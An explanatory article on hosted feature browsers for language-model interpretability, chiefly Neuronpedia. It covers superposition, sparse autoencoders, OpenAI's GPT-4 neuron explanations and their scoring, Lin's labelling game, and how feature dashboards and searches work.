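# Neuronpedia and other hosted platforms for browsing features and circuits in language models

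## What a hosted feature browser is

A hosted feature browser is a website where visitors can examine the inner workings of a language model without downloading the model or writing code. Its basic entry is the feature, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that tends to occur when the text concerns a particular thing, such as engines or the word "people". Each feature has its own page, called a dashboard, with example passages, a short label and usually a box for trying the feature on a new sentence. The largest open site of this kind is Neuronpedia, which Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started in the summer of 2023. It supports interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their output.

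### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, called a vector. A stack of layers then processes these vectors, and a last step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in an introduction from Google, use "activations" to mean the output of each hidden layer. Activations change with every text, while the model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same.

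The layers come in two sorts. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, while feed-forward layers, or MLPs, work on each position separately. Neither sort replaces the vector it receives: each computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) built its analysis on this fact, and *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of reading notes on that paper, gives the arithmetic. For one attention layer and the MLP after it:

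x₁ = x₀ + Σ h(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + m(x₁)

Here x₀ is the incoming vector, the sum runs over the attention heads h (the parallel units of an attention layer), and m is the MLP. The running total x is the residual stream. Because every layer reads from it and adds to it, early layers can leave information there for later ones. *Talking Heads* found that some layers in two language models wrote features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them out. The stream is therefore an obvious place to look for the information a model is carrying at a given depth.

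A neuron is one unit of an MLP layer. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. Because that function acts on each neuron separately, there is some reason to expect a single neuron to mean something. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a basis with this property privileged. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could transform its coordinates with an invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the weights that follow, and have the same model with different coordinates. A catalogue of the residual stream therefore has to list directions found by other means.

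### Why single neurons are hard to read

Even in the MLP layers, where each neuron could in principle have one meaning, neurons often have several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Its label would have to be a list, and someone who saw that the neuron was active would not know which item on the list had caused it.

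The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a small model to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and varying how often each feature was present. When the features were always present, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 percent sparsity, with each feature absent four times out of five, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent sparsity, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

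Superposition causes interference between features. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, and the cosine of 72 degrees is about 0.31, so a feature at full strength also registers as each of its neighbours at roughly a third of full strength. The model must filter out this interference or work despite it. Sparsity reduces the problem, since two features that are seldom present are very seldom present together. Large models also have far more room than a plane. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical ones may need directions with less interference.

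It is less certain how much of this applies to real language models. Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear what to generalise from their toy networks. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) still describes superposition as a hypothesised cause.

A neuron can also come to respond to several features without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, only one of which is present at a time and each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is active only on A, the model predicts the next token perfectly when A is present and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is active on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is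 ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds to two features. The group had tried to train models whose neurons each respond to one feature, but gave up, partly for this reason. They instead left the model unchanged and used a second network to separate its features after training.

### The sparse autoencoder

That second network is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It takes a vector x of activations, from an MLP layer or from the residual stream, and rewrites it as a combination of a few features out of a large stock:

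f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant vector b_enc and sets negative results to zero, which leaves a list f with one number per feature. Most of these numbers are zero, and the others give the strength of the features that are active. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds the activations. Each column of W_dec is the direction belonging to one feature, and x̂ is the sum of the active directions, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant. (Bricken and colleagues subtract the decoder's constant from x before encoding, which amounts to a different b_enc.)

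Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the active features, with weight λ. Raising λ leaves fewer features active and makes each easier to interpret, but it worsens the reconstruction of x. The columns of W_dec have to keep a fixed length. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W_dec, without making f any sparser.

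Bricken and colleagues applied this to a model with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on eight billion samples of the model's activations, and studied one with 4,096 features in detail. Later autoencoders often keep the same overall design but change its components. For example, one that Neuronpedia hosts for layer 10 of Google's Gemma-2-9B replaces ReLU with JumpReLU, which sets everything below a threshold to zero. It has 16,384 features, and about 114 of them are active on an average token, according to the figure in its file name.

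Bricken and colleagues left open whether a model really consists of such features or whether they are a convenient description after the fact. They also didn't find a satisfactory single measure of how good a set of features is. A low loss shows that the features can reconstruct the activations, but it doesn't show that a person can understand them, so somebody has to look at the features themselves.

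The other tools on these sites build on the same idea. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to reproduce an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, so that its features can stand in for the layer. A label, or explanation, is the short text on a dashboard describing what a feature is supposed to represent. Steering means changing a model's output by adding or limiting a chosen direction in its activations while it runs. An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are active features, and its edges are estimates of how much each feature contributed to the next. Anthropic, which released software for drawing these graphs, says they only partly reveal the steps behind an output.

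### Why it takes a website

A trained autoencoder is a file containing two matrices and two lists of constants. Nothing in the file indicates that feature 31 has to do with engines. To find that out, someone has to run the model over a large sample of text, note where feature 31 activates most strongly, and read those passages.

This takes an afternoon at most for one feature, but there are a great many features. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so one autoencoder of 16,384 features per layer gives about 688,000 features for the MLP outputs, and a second set for the residual stream doubles that. Even for a single layer of Pythia-70M, a small model with 70 million parameters, Neuronpedia hosts 32,768 features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that people cannot interpret this many features by hand, and uses language models to label features instead.

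The text sample is also large. The Pythia dashboards use 32,768 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 4.2 million tokens. Neuronpedia's developers use 24,576 prompts of the same length in their instructions for preparing new dashboards, which the software directory Ecosyste.ms reproduces from the project's code repository. They allow 30 minutes to a few hours for each autoencoder. At 30 minutes each, a set with one autoencoder per layer for all 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B would take one machine 21 hours. Without a hosted copy, every research group that wanted to look at the same features would have to repeat the work.

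A feature can also have labels, which vary with the model that generates them. Feature 31 in an autoencoder for layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-IT, which Google tuned to follow instructions, has three labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4o-mini generated "references to engines, engine performance, and related technical specifications", and two Gemini models each generated "engine".

Stored examples and labels also leave gaps that only a running model can fill. A feature that is active on one token in a million will appear about four times in a sample of 4.2 million tokens, which is little evidence for a label. Visitors need to test their guesses on new sentences, including ones that should leave the feature inactive, and that requires the model, the autoencoder and usually a graphics processor (GPU). *NNsight and NDIF*, which presents a shared service for experiments on large models, also cites limited computing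 resources and the engineering each experiment demands as obstacles.

### The three parts of a platform

Neuronpedia meets these needs with a database of precomputed results, servers that run models on request, and a front end that connects visitors to both.

A hosted feature browser's database holds the features, their example activations and their labels, along with users' accounts and lists. One machine makes the long pass over the text sample once, so visitors don't have to. Opening a dashboard then takes only a database lookup and needs no GPU. The drawback is that somebody else chose the sample and the labels.

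Live inference, which means running the model on the visitor's own text, takes the most computing power. Each model needs a separate instance of the inference server, with the model and its autoencoders in memory. Other servers generate labels and compute attribution graphs. Visitors do not need to have a GPU, download anything or write code. Because GPU time is scarce, Neuronpedia saves the results of steering and of searches that run text through a model, so someone who reopens or shares the page gets them at once. Running the model again would add about ten seconds, or much longer when the GPUs are busy. The site does not save quick tests of a single feature because they take so little computation.

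The speed of these servers determines how many requests a visitor may make and how large a model the site can offer. Lin (2026), in *Introducing*, presented interp-engine, the software that now runs the site's models. In his own benchmarks on the large model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it handled more than 40 times as much work as Hugging Face's widely used Transformers library. He expected the gain to allow higher request limits, larger models and longer texts.

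The front end consists of the website and an API, which lets other programs use the same functions. Visitors can use the website without programming. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* explains that the web address of a dashboard consists of the model, the autoencoder and the feature's number, so a researcher who cites a feature can link directly to its page. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, notes that a group can keep the front end and use its own inference server, provided the server follows the same published specification.

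### Neuronpedia's size in November 2026

In late November 2026, Neuronpedia's home page offered more than five terabytes of data and a search across 50 million features and other vectors. It listed 43 models, from GPT2-Small to Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 37 releases, each containing the data for one paper or project. The site needs public weights to run a model, so it does not include the closed flagship systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The collection also includes 8.6 million MLP neurons, 1.3 million explanations from the community and, according to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models.

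These figures come from the site itself, and they are not always consistent. The 8.6 million neurons come from nine models according to the home page, but ten according to the *Introduction*. In March 2025 Lin counted 11 models, four terabytes of data, and more than 60 million features and concepts, compared with the site's current figure of 50 million. The newer number may cover only what the search can reach.

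## Neuron catalogues and a labelling game, 2020 to 2023

The sites that came before Neuronpedia catalogued neurons. OpenAI released the first, Microscope, in April 2020. Its announcement, *Microscope*, describes a collection of visualizations for every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models, although it later gives the number as nine. Three years later, OpenAI had a language model write a label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, and Johnny Lin built a game in which people tried to write better labels.

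### Microscope and Neuroscope

For each model, according to InfoQ (2020), Microscope held synthetic pictures called feature visualizations, images from a dataset that activated neurons strongly, and plots of how neurons responded to families of artificial images. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, trace feature visualization to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan, who proposed looking for the input x that a neuron responds to most:

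x* = arg max h(θ, x), with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the neuron's activation and θ is the network's weights. The constant ρ fixes the size of the input, so that the search can't increase h just by making every pixel value larger. The search starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step in whatever direction increases h. In a network for recognising handwritten digits, this produced lines and curves for early neurons and whole digits for late ones. Microscope used a refined version that Chris Olah published in 2017.

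Researchers could already make these pictures themselves, because the models and the drawing software were public. But drawing a full set can take hundreds of GPU hours, and looking up one neuron took minutes. Microscope cut that to seconds, and OpenAI said the faster searching led to the discovery of some unexpected features. Each neuron also had its own link, so readers could check claims about it. OpenAI's example was a claim that neuron 447 in layer 4c of a model called InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from layer 4b. Readers could open the pages for all three neurons, and the links showed which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the claim was about.

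Microscope left interpretation to the visitor, who had to notice, for example, that the pictures for a neuron all contained wheels. It covered a small, fixed set of models, none of which was originally a language model. Feucht and Bau still referred to the site in September 2024, but it is uncertain whether it is online in late 2026.

Feature visualization is harder to apply to text because tokens, unlike pixels, can't be adjusted by small amounts. Neuroscope, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda released in 2022, used existing text instead. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) describes it as a database of the 20 passages, each 1,024 tokens long, that activate each neuron most. It covered 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models and a range of small research models. The text sample depended on the model's training data. For models trained on OpenWebText,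 a collection of web pages, the sample was nine billion tokens, or about 8.8 million passages, so the page for a neuron showed roughly one passage in 440,000.

This is a very small and unusual selection, and Garde and colleagues warn that a neuron's behaviour on its strongest examples may not be representative. They also found the existing tools hard to use. Their own site, DeepDecipher, made Neuroscope's data available through an API and added a search for neurons that respond to a given token. In a small six-layer model, the search found seven neurons for "hello" and none for "hola". Of the eight it found for "apple", five concerned the company, two concerned the fruit and one was ambiguous.

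Lists of top examples work even less well for many newer models. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, point out that models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the residual stream and multiply them after passing one, the gate, through a nonlinear function. For the version in Llama, the activation is

a = Swish(gate) × in

Swish resembles ReLU but gives small negative values for negative inputs. The activation is therefore positive when both sums are positive or both are negative, though it is usually much smaller in the second case. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B whose output weights correspond to the word "again". Where both sums were positive, they saw no pattern in the top examples, which included the tokens "door" and the end of "volcanoes". "Again" was often the correct or a plausible next word where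 both sums were negative, as after "once". A list of the largest positive activations would have contained only the examples with no pattern.

Neuroscope was apparently still online in February 2026, when Gerstner and Schütze described it in the present tense. They said that it offered little besides the top activations and that nobody was updating it for newer models.

### A label, a prediction and a score

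Neuroscope's visitors, like Microscope's, had to work out for themselves what the examples had in common. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in all. At one minute per neuron, a person working 40 hours a week would need about two and a half years to examine them all.

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this task in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Nick Cammarata, who had also contributed to Microscope, had the idea of asking GPT-4 for explanations, and William Saunders devised the method for scoring them. OpenAI published the paper on May 9, 2023, together with the labels, the code and Neuron Viewer, a website for viewing the labels.

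The procedure starts like Neuroscope, by running a large amount of text through GPT-2 XL and recording every neuron's activation on every token. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the text was 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from the model's training data. For each neuron, GPT-4 received the five excerpts with the highest activations, as lists of tokens with their activations, and returned a short description. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), gives 50,000 excerpts and the top 20 instead. For instance, neuron 546 in the first layer is active on words like "retailers" and "shops", and one description of it is "words related to retail and stores".

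The second step tests the label. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the label and some new excerpts, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token. It has no access to the real activations, so the label is its only information about this particular neuron.

The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²]

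Here aᵢ is the real activation on token i, pᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and p̄ are their averages. Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9 and 0. Both lists average 2.5. Subtracting the average leaves −2.5, −2.5, 5.5 and −0.5 for the real activations and −2.5, −1.5, 6.5 and −2.5 for the predictions. The products of each pair add up to 47, and the squares add up to 43 and 57 respectively. The score is 47 / √(43 × 57), or about 0.95.

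The simulator in this example missed the activation on the fourth token altogether. If it had also predicted 0 for the second token, the score would have risen to 0.97, because the third token dominates the calculation. A label that describes only what activates a neuron most strongly can therefore score very well. The scale of the predictions doesn't affect the score, so predictions of 0, 10, 90 and 0 would also score 0.95.

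The choice of excerpts matters too. Most neurons are seldom active, so a few random excerpts may contain hardly any activations to predict. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI used ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. The paper shows how a wrong label can get a perfect score on such a sample. For example, a neuron might be active only on "2000" but have the label "year 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but this lowers the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. The top five would contain it only by coincidence. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent.

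Bills and colleagues also had a more demanding test, which Atkinson and Feucht call the gold standard. It puts the simulator's predictions into GPT-2 XL in place of the neuron's real activations, and measures how far the model's output moves:

ablation score = 1 − D(predicted) / D(mean)

D(predicted) is the average distance between the altered and the original next-token probabilities. D(mean) is the same distance when the neuron's average activation replaces the real values. A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged, and 0 means they do no better than the neuron's average activation. This test took a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred higher-scoring labels, in case a label was helping the simulator in a way a human reader could not follow.

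### Most labels scored poorly

OpenAI published a label and a score for each of the 307,200 neurons. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8 and that the "vast majority" scored poorly. Huang and colleagues put the number of labels scoring at least 0.8 at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent. Atkinson and Feucht reported an average score of 0.147 in layer 10.

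Lee and colleagues found that most of the 1,000 best-scoring neurons, whose scores ran from 0.83 to 0.98, were in the first few layers. OpenAI conceded that most of its well-explained neurons were not very interesting, and that GPT-4 had failed to understand many interesting ones. Scores fell in deeper layers, and they fell sharply when the researchers applied the method to larger models.

A low score can mean that GPT-4 described the neuron badly, that the simulator misapplied a good description, or that no short description exists. All three seem to have contributed. Human-written labels were better than GPT-4's, so the labels themselves could be improved. Scores also rose when GPT-4 proposed counterexamples to its own label and revised the label after seeing the neuron's activations on them.

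The simulator's effect on scores shows up in Lee and colleagues' experiments. Scoring required token probabilities, which outsiders could not get from GPT-4, so they used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator. They used GPT-4 and OpenAI's original prompt to write new labels for neurons whose published scores were all above 0.35, and the new labels averaged only 0.23. Some of this drop is to be expected when neurons chosen for high scores are measured again, and OpenAI's published labels had gone through extra revision. Still, such labels did much better with human raters. Five of the paper's authors, who did not know which prompt had produced which label, gave those from the original prompt an average of 4.37 out of 5 on neurons from the same group.

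The largest obstacle was probably that so many neurons are polysemantic. Bills and colleagues therefore looked for directions, meaning weighted combinations of neurons, that were easier to explain. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulator's predictions better, and repeated the last two steps. In layer 10, this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718, which is higher than the scores of about 98.5 percent of the original neurons. Unlike sparse autoencoder training, this search favoured directions that were easy to label.

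Even a high score revealed little about what a neuron does for the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might cause later layers to start the next word with a capital letter, or it might keep count of sentences, but the label would be the same either way. Later tests, including Huang and colleagues', found high error rates even among the best-scoring labels.

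### Players against GPT-4

Lin started Neuronpedia that summer as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. He used OpenAI's data and code and Neuroscope's examples, and Saunders advised him informally. Within about three weeks, the site had become a game. Players saw the passages on which a neuron was most active, along with any existing labels, and could vote for a label or write their own. The site scored new labels with OpenAI's method and showed players whether they had beaten GPT-4.

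Later versions were a role-playing game with pixel art, a leaderboard and a shop. In "Explain Mode" players wrote labels, and in "Dig Mode" they checked other people's labels and earned "Bones", which they could spend on hats for their characters and pets. Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart supplied about 3,000 usable features from sparse autoencoders, and players labelled those as well as neurons.

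Scoring a label cost about 24 cents at first. Lin paid for this himself until he received a short grant, so he limited players to three new labels a day and later to ten. The price was not unusual for the method. EleutherAI, a research group that later built a cheaper system, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each.

Players wrote more than 3,000 labels during the beta, and over half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. By the end, players had written more than 10,000 labels, and Lin reports that half of them beat GPT-4's.

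That result is weaker than it sounds. If the players had been as good as GPT-4, and scoring errors had favoured neither side, about half of their labels would still have beaten GPT-4's. The players also had the advantage of seeing GPT-4's label before writing their own, and they could try again if they lost. One commenter on Neuronpedia wrote that their first answer had been slightly better, but that they had to resubmit because it didn't show as beating GPT. And since most of GPT-4's labels for neurons scored poorly, a player could beat one and still have a poor label.

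The scores also reflected the biases of the simulator, the language model that made the predictions. For a neuron active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label is something like "cat with a color before it", but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher because the simulator tended to ignore context. One player complained of "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another that the correct answer had received a very low ranking. A third admitted to having written the top-scoring label for a neuron when another player's was better. Some learned to reword their answers until the score went up.

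The comparison shows that people could often write labels that let a language model predict a neuron's activations better than GPT-4's labels did. That is useful if the labels are meant for a model to read, but it does not show whether the players' labels were more accurate. Testing that would have required human judges who did not know who had written each label. Dig Mode came closest to such a test, and players verified more than 2,000 labels in the beta, but Lin had not yet connected their verdicts to the scores.

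This complicated Lin's original plan for the game, which was to use the players' labels to fine-tune models that would explain neurons accurately. A model trained on the highest-scoring labels would probably have learned the scorer's preferences along with the players' insights.

Some of the first players, several of them interpretability researchers, had a more basic objection: single neurons were the wrong thing to label. Comments on the site partly support this view. Players called many neurons a polysemantic mess, or reported that a neuron seemed to be active on all words. In contrast, one commenter praised an autoencoder feature for picking out story synopses without depending on any particular word.

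Lin closed the game in early 2024. He still found it interesting, but it served only "one facet of a specific research question", and he wanted a platform that more researchers could use for their own work. He credits Joseph Bloom, who researched sparse autoencoders, with the change of direction. Neuronpedia turned to autoencoder features, and neurons were not the focus of a major release again until November 2026.

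## Feature dashboards and search, from 2024

In March 2024, Lin and Bloom's *Announcing Neuronpedia* presented the rebuilt site as a host for other people's sparse autoencoders. The site already had more than 600,000 dashboards, including those for Bloom's autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 Small and for a set that Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski had trained on the outputs of attention layers. Researchers could submit their autoencoders through a short form and could expect to wait a week or two.

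Lin and Bloom compared their plan to shared genomics databases, which let laboratories build on each other's results. They called themselves "cautiously optimistic" about autoencoders and hoped the site would help people find out quickly if the method was poor.

### Anthropic's browser

The new dashboards followed a website that Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had published with their paper in October 2023. It covered the features of 90 autoencoders trained on one-layer models. Each feature's page showed passages that activated it, the output tokens it made more or less likely, and how the model's predictions changed when the researchers removed the feature. A second view listed every feature active on each token of 25 prepared texts.

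Callum McDougall rebuilt these pages as an open-source library called sae-vis, which Neuronpedia used to make its dashboards. The *sae-vis announcement post* describes two views, one for a single feature and one for a single prompt. *SAEDashboard*, a later adaptation of the library, produces dashboards in bulk. Neuronpedia also ran the models on its own servers, so visitors could enter their own text as well as view prepared texts.

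### The dashboard for "lens"

Feature 130263 in layer 11 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, has a typical dashboard. The feature seems to be about camera lenses. It comes from an autoencoder with 131,072 features that Andy Arditi trained on the model's residual stream and released with a project on misaligned personas in open-weight models.

The core of any dashboard is a list of the passages in which the feature was most active. The examples for Arditi's release come from both chats and other text, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. Such a list is good evidence of what activates a feature most strongly, but weaker activations can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues measured this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens and 81 percent of the tokens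 on which the feature was active. The share was only 25 percent where the feature was barely active and 98 percent where its activation exceeded 5, so a list of top passages would have shown almost nothing but Arabic.

The list also can't show text that fits a feature's concept but doesn't activate the feature. The Arabic feature, for example, was inactive on the prefix that means "the", where a different feature was active.

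A reader of the 2024 announcement objected that the features might reflect patterns in the text and have little to do with the model. The reply cited a test in which Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a model with random weights. Many of the resulting features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". A feature that responds to the word "lens" would look much the same, so its top passages alone don't show that the model has learned anything about lenses.

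The dashboard next shows the feature's activation density and a histogram. Feature 130263 has a density of 0.004 percent, or one token in 25,000. Density helps to check a label, because a feature active on every twentieth token would be very unlikely to be about lenses. The histogram shows how often each strength of activation occurs. Most activations can be weak, in which case the top passages represent only a small part of the feature's behaviour.

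The lists of promoted and suppressed tokens concern the feature's effect on the output. A language model ends with a matrix that turns the final residual stream vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. To estimate a feature's effect on token t, the software multiplies two vectors:

w(t) = d · u(t)

Here d is the feature's direction, taken from the decoder, and u(t) is the token's column in the output matrix. A positive w(t) means the feature raises the token's score. For feature 130263, the first four tokens Neuronpedia lists are forms of "lens": " lens" (0.12), " Lens" (0.11), " lenses" (0.10) and "Lens" without the leading space (0.09). The next six tokens all have a weight of 0.07 and include "Sense", " lush" and ".ArrayList". The ten most suppressed tokens all have a weight of −0.06, with no obvious connection between them.

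The drop after the fourth token matters because small weights can arise by chance. The vocabulary has more than 100,000 tokens, so some of their columns will line up slightly with any direction. Bricken and colleagues attributed the many small weights of their Arabic feature to interference from superposition, and treated only the outliers as important. By that standard, feature 130263 promotes "lens" and suppresses no particular token. This also partly answers the reader's objection, because the autoencoder's training did not use the output matrix.

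However, the calculation skips the 20 layers that come after layer 11 in this 32-layer model, and those layers can change or cancel what the feature contributes. Even in a one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues saw several ways the weights could overstate a feature's effect. For example, the feature might be active only where other features had already made the promoted tokens extremely unlikely. They ruled this out by removing the feature and running the model again.

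The text that activates a feature and the tokens it promotes can also be quite different. Neuronpedia labels a feature of one of Google's Gemma 3 models "documentation links and related topics". The feature promotes "Introduction", "Concepts" and "Installation", words one would expect to come next, and suppresses "documentation" itself. In other cases the promoted tokens suggest that a label is too vague. Neuronpedia labels a feature in layer 17 of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B "temporal references and the concept of time duration", followed by a phrase about recovery and institutional change. The promoted tokens are more specific and include "future", "next", "tomorrow" and "upcoming".

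Another part of the dashboard lists similar features, measured by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Close neighbours suggest that the autoencoder has divided one subject among several features, as with the Arabic ones. These features can still be active on different tokens, because their activation depends on the encoder.

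Each label comes with the name of the language model that wrote it and the method it used. Feature 130263 has two labels. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "lens" with Neuronpedia's *np_max-act* method, which forces the model to be concise and gives it the token at each peak along with 24 tokens around it. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the second at a user's request, using OpenAI's older method from 2023. That label describes "technical camera-equipment terms", most strongly "lens", and also related words such as "aperture" and "focal".

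These labels lead to different predictions. If the first is complete, "aperture" should not activate the feature. The second suggests that the feature might not activate on contact lenses, or on the phrase "through the lens of history". Visitors can check by typing such sentences into the test box, which runs the model and shows the feature's activation on every token. Lin and Bloom considered this kind of testing crucial because top examples can mislead. They demonstrated it with a sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, on a GPT-2 feature that seemed to be about Star Wars. A test like theirs can only weakly support a label, since the feature might also activate on many other names. It is more informative to find a sentence that should activate the feature but doesn't.

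### Limits of the text sample

Everything on a dashboard that comes from stored activations depends on the text the developers ran through the model. In 2024 they said they sampled this text at random from the model's own training data. That is possible only when the data are public, and later dashboards often use other text instead. For the "lens" feature, Neuronpedia lists the source of the text only as "Various" and does not give the number of prompts.

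Other dashboards are more exact. The one for the "future" feature used 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. One for Neuronpedia's collection on Gemma-2-2B used 36,864 prompts of the same length, or 4.7 million tokens. In a sample of 3.1 million tokens, a feature as rare as "lens" would be active about 126 times, which is enough to fill a list of examples, although several may come from the same passage. A feature that is active on one token in ten million has a 73 percent chance of never being active in that sample. Its dashboard would then look the same as that of a feature that is never active on any text.

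The length of the prompts matters too. One of the autoencoders for Gemma-2-9B-IT is set to a context size of 1,024 tokens, but Neuronpedia built its dashboards from 128-token prompts. The dashboards therefore could not show a feature responding to something 500 tokens earlier, such as a name repeated late in a story. The text came from the Pile, a general collection of documents, even though the model is tuned for chat, so features active mainly when the model is answering a user would have few good examples. Arditi's mixture of chats and other text avoids this second problem.

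### Two ways to search

A visitor who doesn't know a feature's number can search by label or by running a text through the model. The label search, called "Search Explanations", ranks features by how close their labels are in meaning to the query. Searches of this kind usually use a separate language model to turn every stored label into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same model then turns the query into a vector, and the software returns the labels with the closest vectors. The query never passes through the model whose features the visitor is looking for. Visitors can search the whole site or only one release, model or autoencoder.

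"Search via Inference" works from activations. The server runs the visitor's passage through the model, and the autoencoder's encoder calculates the activation of every feature on every token. By default, the site then ranks each feature i by its highest activation anywhere in the passage:

s(i) = max over t of fᵢ(t)

Here fᵢ(t) is the activation of feature i on token t. Visitors can also select particular words and repeat the search, and the site then ranks features by the sum of their activations on those tokens. In Neuronpedia's example, the search text is a sentence about Dickens' *Great Expectations*. When the visitor selects the two words of the title, the results change, and the top result is a feature that is active on "Great".

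In April 2025, Lin added a version of the search that finds the strongest features for each token separately (Lin, 2025, *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*). It normally ranks features by the number of tokens on which they appear. The choice of ranking can change which features come first. For example, suppose feature A has activations of 0, 9 and 0 on three tokens, while feature B has 4, 4 and 4. Feature A ranks first by highest activation (9 to 4), but feature B ranks first by the sum (12 to 9) and by the number of tokens (three to one).

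Lin's version also lets visitors hide features that are active too often and the marker at the start of a text, whose activations can be high enough to obscure the other results. It searches only one autoencoder at a time. The older inference search can cover all the layers in a set, but a ranking by raw activation can favour later layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream and the stream's vectors tend to grow. Filtering by layer helps.

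The label search and the inference search often disagree, because the first depends on a feature's written label and the second on how the feature activates on one passage. For example, Neuronpedia has two labels for a feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote "phrases related to the act of searching or looking for something", and GPT-4o-mini wrote "instances of the word 'search' and its variations". A query about looking for lost keys is close to the first label and much further from the second. The visitor would have to run such a sentence through the model to learn whether the feature is active on it.

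A label search can't find a feature that has no label, though an inference search can. An inference search may also miss features that a label search would find. A passage activates features for grammar, position and individual words as well as for its subject, and the one the visitor wants may be far down the list or inactive. When Lin searched with a text about the Magna Carta, the top feature was active on 14 tokens and had the label "historical references". This fits the text, but someone interested in medieval charters would probably have to search the labels for something more specific.

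### Links, lists and the API

Saved searches, like dashboards, have their own URLs. A dashboard link posted on Slack or Twitter shows a preview image with the feature's ID. Other websites can also embed live dashboards. Hussein and colleagues, for example, end their introduction to autoencoders with an interactive Neuronpedia demo, which follows their own searchable map of 16,384 features, many of them about programming.

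A link identifies a specific model, autoencoder and feature, but the labels on the page can change. In late 2025, Neuronpedia used a new method to replace or supplement many labels for the Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia's *np_acts-logits-general* describes the method as relying more on the labelling model's intelligence than on instructions. One feature now has both its old label, "references to a dashboard interface or related components in code", and a new one, "dashboard". Researchers who quote a label should therefore name the method and model that produced it.

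Users can bookmark features, comment on them, vote for labels and collect features in lists with descriptions. The lists help when a claim concerns a group of features. Bloom used them in a post on the forum LessWrong so that readers could open each feature he discussed.

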